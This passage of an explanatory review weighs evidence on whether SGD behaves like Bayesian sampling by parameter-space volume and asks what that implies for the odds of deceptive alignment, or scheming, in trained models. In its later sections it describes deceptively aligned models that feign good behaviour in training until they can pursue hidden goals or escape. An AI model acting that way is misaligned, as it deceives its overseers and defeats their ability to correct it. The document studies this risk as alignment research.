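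On this view, a narrow network has to learn features because it can't represent the right function with random early layers, while a wide enough network can. An ImageNet picture has about 200,000 input values, and the layers of a standard network are at least a hundred times narrower. Mingard therefore thought a sensible null hypothesis was that SGD approximates random sampling at larger scales too. He called this a conjecture and said he would accept it only after a rigorous comparison in finite networks.

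The argument about frozen layers has a gap, because redrawing only the last layer can give different results from redrawing the whole network. Suppose that two settings of the early layers, A and B, are equally likely, and that one in ten random last layers fits the data with A but only one in a thousand with B. If we draw the early layers once, freeze them and redraw the last layer until the network fits, we end up with A half the time. If we redraw the whole network after every failure, we end up with A about 99% of the time. The two procedures agree when all early layers make a fit equally easy, as they do at infinite width. In a narrow network, redrawing the whole network favours early layers that make the data easier to fit, which is a kind of feature learning.

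interstice's reply was different. There are at least three ways to fit a function that a narrow random network can't: widen the network and train only the last layer, resample every layer, or train every layer with SGD. All three can fit the data, but interstice saw no reason for them to have the same inductive bias. SGD might build one neuron that detects cars, while an NNGP would imitate it with a vast sum of random features, which would probably generalise worse. interstice admitted that this was partly conjecture.

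Mingard answered that the NNGP discards information about the weights, so a very wide network might learn features under random sampling even though its NNGP does not show them. interstice later found a paper showing that, in the infinite-width limit, the posterior distribution of the weights is the same as the prior in every layer except the last. Random sampling therefore learns no features in that limit, whereas the mathematician Greg Yang had shown that SGD can if the network's parameters are scaled differently. Neither Mingard nor interstice had direct evidence about narrow networks. They agreed about the existing experiments but disagreed about what would happen on harder problems.

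### Direct tests

Later researchers tested actual random sampling on small problems, without the NNGP. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues trained networks with several methods that do not use gradients, including "Guess and Check", which is random sampling. They found test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples, which supports the view that the optimiser hardly matters.

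In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein showed that part of the agreement between SGD and random sampling came from a poor choice of starting weights. They fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in the earlier work, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and random sampling 82.8%. With standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3% and random sampling stayed about the same.

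The large weights had made the networks' outputs so large that the loss was almost zero as soon as a network fitted the data. The gradients then became tiny and SGD almost stopped. Random sampling was unaffected, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive constant doesn't change the labels these networks predict. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from randomly sampled networks that already fitted the data perfectly, SGD improved nearly all of them.

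This is the strongest direct evidence that SGD contributes a useful bias. The architecture alone cut the error from 50%, the rate for guessing, to about 17%, and SGD cut it further to about 4%. But 16 images is very few, and Mingard and colleagues had found that SGD matched the posterior much more closely as they went from 1,000 to 20,000 training images. They also usually stopped training at the first perfect fit, while Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes. The compute needed for random sampling grows exponentially with the number of examples, so researchers can run it only on very small training sets, where Mingard's account predicts the worst agreement.

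Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under random sampling, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse under random sampling and the same or worse under SGD, so they attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful when data is plentiful.

The theoretical results do not fully match this. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) contains proofs about matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which a model learns a matrix as a product of several others. In this setting, random sampling generalises worse as width increases, and is then provably inferior to gradient descent. It generalises better as depth increases, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw in their image classifiers.

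Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for networks with the common ReLU activation. They considered a network of width W and depth D, with parameters drawn uniformly from all the bounded settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the error is at most about

wdWD / n

ignoring logarithms and constants. Take a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, which has about nine million weights between its hidden layers, and suppose that a network of width 10 and depth 3 would do. The numerator is then 300,000, so the guarantee needs far fewer examples than there are weights.

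The proof shows that the small network can be built into the large one in a huge number of slightly different ways, which together fill a large volume. The theorem is a partial version of statement B, with "simple" meaning that a small network can compute the function. A related bound holds even if some of the training labels are wrong. The theorem shows that random sampling can generalise without an optimiser, but it does not show that SGD behaves like random sampling. The bound also gets weaker as the network gets wider.

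Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume of the region around a trained network's parameters in which its behaviour hardly changes. They also trained an image classifier with an extra term that encouraged mistakes on a held-out set, so that it fitted the training data but generalised badly. The region around this "poisoned" network was smaller than the region around the normal one, as the volume account predicts. But the estimates may be far from the true volumes, and the region around one network is only part of the total volume of the function it computes.

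Later evidence on feature learning mostly favours interstice. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), by Göring, London and colleagues including Mingard and Louis, compares networks with their NTKs. On some artificial tasks, the networks' errors were orders of magnitude lower than the NTKs' once there were more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the two performed comparably up to about 10,000 examples. The paper attributes the networks' advantage to the features they learn.

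But they also found that the amount of feature learning does not predict generalisation. Standard measures of how much a network's internal representations change often gave similar values for real and shuffled labels. When the values differed, rescaling the output could remove the difference with little effect on test error. So the change in representation matters only if it produces useful features, and current measures do not detect whether it does. These results do not show whether random sampling in a finite network would find the same features.

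### Models that do not fit their data perfectly

P_B(f|S) assumes a perfect fit to the training set. Language models are typically trained on most of their text only once and do not fit it perfectly. No parameter setting could predict every next word with certainty, because the same passage can continue in different ways. Wentworth's counting argument also fails, because a model with 31 million parameters and billions of words of training text has far more equations than unknowns. k−N is therefore negative, and there is no reason to expect a surface of perfect fits.

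There is a version of the Bayesian claim that does not need one. As Scherlis and Belrose set it out, the posterior density of a parameter setting θ is proportional to

ρ(θ) · exp(−L(θ))

where ρ is the prior density and L is the total loss on the training data. Volume no longer decides everything among the functions that remain. It competes with the loss. Over a billion words, an advantage of one millionth of a unit of loss per word adds up to 1,000 units, which would offset a volume e^1000 times smaller.

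Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of randomly drawing a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at one in 10^360,000,000. This probability, or volume, dropped rapidly at the start of training and then shrank steadily. The estimate comes from a real language model, but it does not show how often training would produce that behaviour. To measure that, they suggest estimating the volume of all the starting points from which training leads to the behaviour, which would be almost the same as P_SGD. Without such an estimate, the claim that SGD approximates Bayesian sampling in language models is an extrapolation from small classifiers.

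The original puzzle is also less pressing for these models. If each passage is new to the model, memorising earlier passages helps little, and the training loss comes close to measuring generalisation to similar text. The prior could still strongly influence how the model behaves on inputs unlike the training data, where many functions with the same loss disagree. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is closer to the original experiments, since a model may pass over the same examples until it fits them. But fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so its "prior" is largely a product of SGD.

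## What the result implies for mesa-optimisation

Every training process has an objective, such as making few errors or getting a high score in a game. In mesa-optimisation, the trained model also has an objective and searches for ways to meet it. The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that Skalse wrote with Evan Hubinger and three others. The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing. In one video game experiment, an agent was supposed to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right, which scored just as well as looking for the coin would have.

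Hubinger thinks most of the existential risk from AI comes from a special case of mesa-optimisation called deceptive alignment, or scheming. A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and understands that training will change that goal if it misbehaves, so it does what its developers want until it can safely pursue the goal. An honest model would behave the same way during training, so which of the two emerges depends on the inductive bias of the training process.

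Mesa-optimisation was part of Skalse's reason for bringing the research to LessWrong. In the 2020 post, Skalse called it quite plausible that neural networks, or something like them, will be a component of artificial general intelligence. Alignment researchers would then need to predict how networks behave in new situations, and Skalse expected inductive bias to be the key to those predictions, including predictions about "the risk of mesa-optimisation". Skalse did not say in the post whether the results make that risk larger or smaller.

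Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, called the work exciting and asked for pushback, because he thought it was evidence that very capable AI would arrive soon. He did not explain why, but in the same comment he compared networks to Solomonoff induction. One possible reason is that if networks already favour simple explanations in roughly that way, general intelligence may require fewer new ideas. He later wrote that if SGD was basically equivalent to random search, this had "huge, huge implications". Hubinger answered that random search was clearly a pretty good first-order approximation, but that there were also second-order effects, and he was unsure how strong or important they were.

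### From volume to mesa-optimisers

An argument from these results to a conclusion about mesa-optimisers needs three premises:

1. Training ends at a function with a probability roughly proportional to its volume.
2. Simple functions have most of the volume.
3. Mesa-optimisers that fit the training data are simple enough to have a large share of that volume. (For a reassuring conclusion, they must instead be complicated enough to have a tiny share.)

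If training samples by volume, the odds of getting a deceptive model rather than an honest one are about

P(deceptive) / P(honest) ≈ V_D / V_H

where V_D and V_H are the volumes of the deceptive and honest models that fit the training set. Nobody in the debate had an estimate of either.

The importance of Hubinger's second-order effects depends on how far this ratio is from one. In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he expressed the ratio in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Developers might overcome a 10-bit preference for deception (odds of about 1,000 to 1) with fairly simple methods, but they might have to redesign training to overcome a 10,000-bit preference. In the main MNIST experiment, a function's probability under SGD was typically within a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits, of its posterior probability. An error of that size could reverse a two-bit preference but would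 hardly affect a 10,000-bit one.

The first premise is also about which function a network learns, while mesa-optimisation is about how the network computes it. Two networks might produce identical routes through a maze, one by search and the other by applying many memorised rules. Even if SGD picks functions in proportion to their volume, it may not do the same for the different ways of computing a single function.

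The second premise is a problem because a short program does not guarantee a large volume. Search procedures may be an example, since they apply the same steps to many candidates. A commenter on the 2020 post suggested that a network without loops might be "blind" to such repetitive algorithms. If so, mesa-optimisers would have a small volume. This argument is less reassuring for language models, which generate text piece by piece and take their earlier output as input, so they can repeat a step many times.

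People have also drawn opposite conclusions about the third premise. In the LessWrong post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, the author imagines asking a future version of Siri for a story. Siri could copy one from the internet, or kidnap a great author and force them to write one. The post's author expects a simplicity bias to favour copying, because the instructions are shorter, but admits that this claim tends to break down under close examination. A commenter pointed out that building a new agent to do a task is sometimes simple, even when the agent's behaviour is complicated to describe. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks simplicity favours deception.

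### What the test images cannot show

The experiments classified functions only by their labels on 100 familiar images, so two models that differ only in unfamiliar situations count as the same function.

Suppose one bucket has 10% of the posterior, and 99% of the volume in it belongs to models that also behave well on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose SGD also ends in this bucket 10% of the time, but half of the networks it produces there behave badly on unfamiliar inputs. P_SGD and P_B would agree perfectly in the experiment, although SGD would be 50 times as likely as random sampling to produce a bad model from that bucket.

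interstice made a related point in the comments under *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*. The similarity between the two distributions was not too surprising, he thought, because the test points came from the distribution that the networks were trained to fit. This undersells the result somewhat, since the two methods also mostly made the same mistakes. But it is a serious objection to using the result as evidence about deception, which by definition does not show up on familiar inputs.

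In his talk, Hubinger gives an example he credits to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both work perfectly on the training data, and they give different answers only when someone swaps the colours. According to Hubinger, networks always learn colour. The two rules would also agree on held-out images with the original colours, so grouping rules by their answers on those images would treat them as the same.

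Researchers could repeat Mingard and colleagues' comparison on images unlike the training data, such as letters or rotated digits, because the NNGP formula gives a distribution over outputs for any set of images. This would test whether SGD still matches the posterior where the training data does little to constrain the outputs, although a digit classifier has no hidden goals to discover.

### Path dependence

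Hubinger used the Mingard results as evidence about path dependence, which the 2022 LessWrong post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. If path dependence is low, researchers can reason about the outcome of training from a prior and the data, and ignore the order in which the model learned things.

If path dependence is low, laboratories with similar training setups would get similarly aligned models. Developers might also be able to build in a prior that disfavours deception, for example by penalising large circuits or long computations. According to the post, this could be possible if SGD is approximately a Bayesian sampler. But a safety check halfway through training would be less useful, because later training could replace whatever the check had found, and it could also undo early attempts to steer the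 model. High path dependence would make early checks and interventions more effective, but small differences between laboratories could then matter a great deal.

In his talk, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. Besides the Mingard results, he cited grokking, in which a network does badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on an exact solution. As counterevidence, he cited a study in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, several times on the same data, and some of the resulting models generalised in completely different ways. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, the same setup can succeed in one run and fail in another.

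The comments under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* added evidence for both low and high path dependence. One commenter noted that language models of many sizes form "induction heads", components that help them continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training. Another cited "ossification" in transfer learning as a sign of high path dependence. A third doubted that one answer applied to all of machine learning, and suggested treating path dependence as something developers could choose when designing a training process. Hubinger also allowed for a continuum between the two.

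The Mingard results are weaker evidence here than the talk implies. Hubinger describes the experiments as comparing the probabilities of "a particular final set of weights", but they compared the probabilities of labellings of 100 images. They also do not show that every run reaches essentially the same solution. Random sampling can return different functions on different runs, and even on MNIST it took a few tens of functions to make up 90% of the probability. If the posterior contains many functions that agree on familiar inputs and disagree elsewhere, a perfect Bayesian sampler would produce models that generalise differently from run to run.

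The BERT results do not refute the Bayesian account, because the differences between runs could come from either the path each run took or repeated draws from a broad posterior. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the spread of the trained models with that of the posterior on the same unfamiliar inputs.

### Why Hubinger expected deception either way

Hubinger reaches the same conclusion if path dependence is high. In that case, he expects a model to learn rough substitutes for the training objective early on, such as going right instead of finding the coin, and to learn how training works later. A small change that makes its existing goals long-term would then give it a reason to perform well in training, so that it could pursue those goals afterwards. He thinks this is easier than correcting every goal.

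For the case where only the prior and the data matter, his argument rests on simplicity. He divides a model into knowledge of the world, a search procedure and an objective, and assumes that deceptive and honest models need the same knowledge and search procedure. An honest model must encode the training objective, or a reliable way to identify it. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, however simple, and work out what its developers want as it runs. As the training objective gets more complicated, only the honest model needs a longer description.

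A commenter objected that a deceptive model also needs a full description of the training objective in its knowledge of the world, and a pointer to that description. Hubinger answered a similar question by saying that the model can derive this from knowledge that every capable model needs, although doing so takes extra computation. He accepts that a bias towards fast computation would disfavour deception, but expects developers to move away from such a bias because it makes models generalise worse.

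His measure of simplicity is the length of the algorithm's code. In a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith complained that discussions of this kind are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how SGD selects for it. The Mingard results don't resolve this, because they concern volume in a particular network's parameter space, and nobody has shown that algorithms with shorter code occupy more of that space.

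### Counting functions or parameters

A dispute in 2024 concerned the same gap. Some people expect models to scheme because many different goals would lead to scheming, while relatively few would make a model both honest and successful in training. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that, by the same reasoning, networks would never generalise. They cited a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the other 100 million or so possible pairs wrong, yet the network generalised.

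Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound, but said he had not been doing that. He would count programs, by imagining a computer that reads random bits. Suppose an honest objective requires 30 particular bits, while a deceptive program requires 20 to have some long-term goal and another 15 to specify which one. The shortest deceptive program is then five bits longer than the honest one. But if almost any continuation of the first 20 bits gives some long-term goal, deceptive programs have a total probability of about 2^−20, which is about 1,000 times the 2^−30 for honest ones. The conclusion depends on "some long-term goal" taking fewer bits to specify than the honest objective.

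One of the post's two authors replied in the comments that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. The same author said the correct measure would be the distribution that supplies the initial parameters, which Mingard and colleagues use. Hubinger said he would be happy to count over the real parameter space, but added, "I don't think we understand it well enough to do so effectively."

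The Mingard results support the critics' choice of what to measure, but they provide no figure for either side's case. They also explain why the analogy with overfitting does not settle the matter. Networks avoid overfitting because functions that generalise have much larger volumes than most alternatives, and a scheming model might belong to either group. Hubinger even considers the lack of overfitting the main reason to expect deception, because he sees deception as a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data.

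Belrose and Pope argue that the known biases of neural networks make scheming less likely. Networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it sees subtle signs that it can escape. This bias is close to Wentworth's idea of smoothness, so whether scheming is likely could depend on what "simple" means. But language models can already give very different answers when a single word changes, so a general preference for smoothness can't rule out such a switch. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Hubinger considers deception the default outcome.

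### Equal performance in training

Later work uses singular learning theory to study solutions that perform similarly in training and generalise differently. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution U with a complex, aligned solution V. Let δ be the extra loss per training example for U, and let Δλ be the amount by which its local learning coefficient, a local version of the RLCT, is lower. After n examples, the Bayesian log-odds are approximately

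log [P(U) / P(V)] ≈ Δλ · log n − δ · n

The first term favours the simpler solution and the second favours the more accurate one. If Δλ is 10 and δ is 0.001, the posterior gives more weight to the misaligned solution until there are about 117,000 examples. With enough data, the more accurate solution gets more weight, because n grows faster than log n.

Deceptive alignment is a harder case. If the honest and deceptive models do equally well in training, δ is zero and the second term disappears. More data of the same kind then makes the posterior favour the simpler model even more strongly. In the example, a million training examples would give odds of 10^60 to 1. This would be good news if the honest model were simpler, but the formula does not determine which model is simpler. A low learning coefficient is also not the same as a short program.

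The formula describes Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD does not necessarily find the parameters the posterior favours. They cite an experiment by Carroll and others (2025) in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and then moved to a more complex one. This resembles the way the posterior shifts as data accumulates, although here the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised.

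*Almost Bayesian*, a 2026 paper by Hennick and De Baerdemacker, models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. It finds that, under reasonable training settings, any local distribution SGD settles into is effectively a Bayesian posterior modified to account for how accessible different regions of parameter space are. The odds of getting a deceptive model would then depend on both the volume of parameter space such models occupy and how easily training can reach them.
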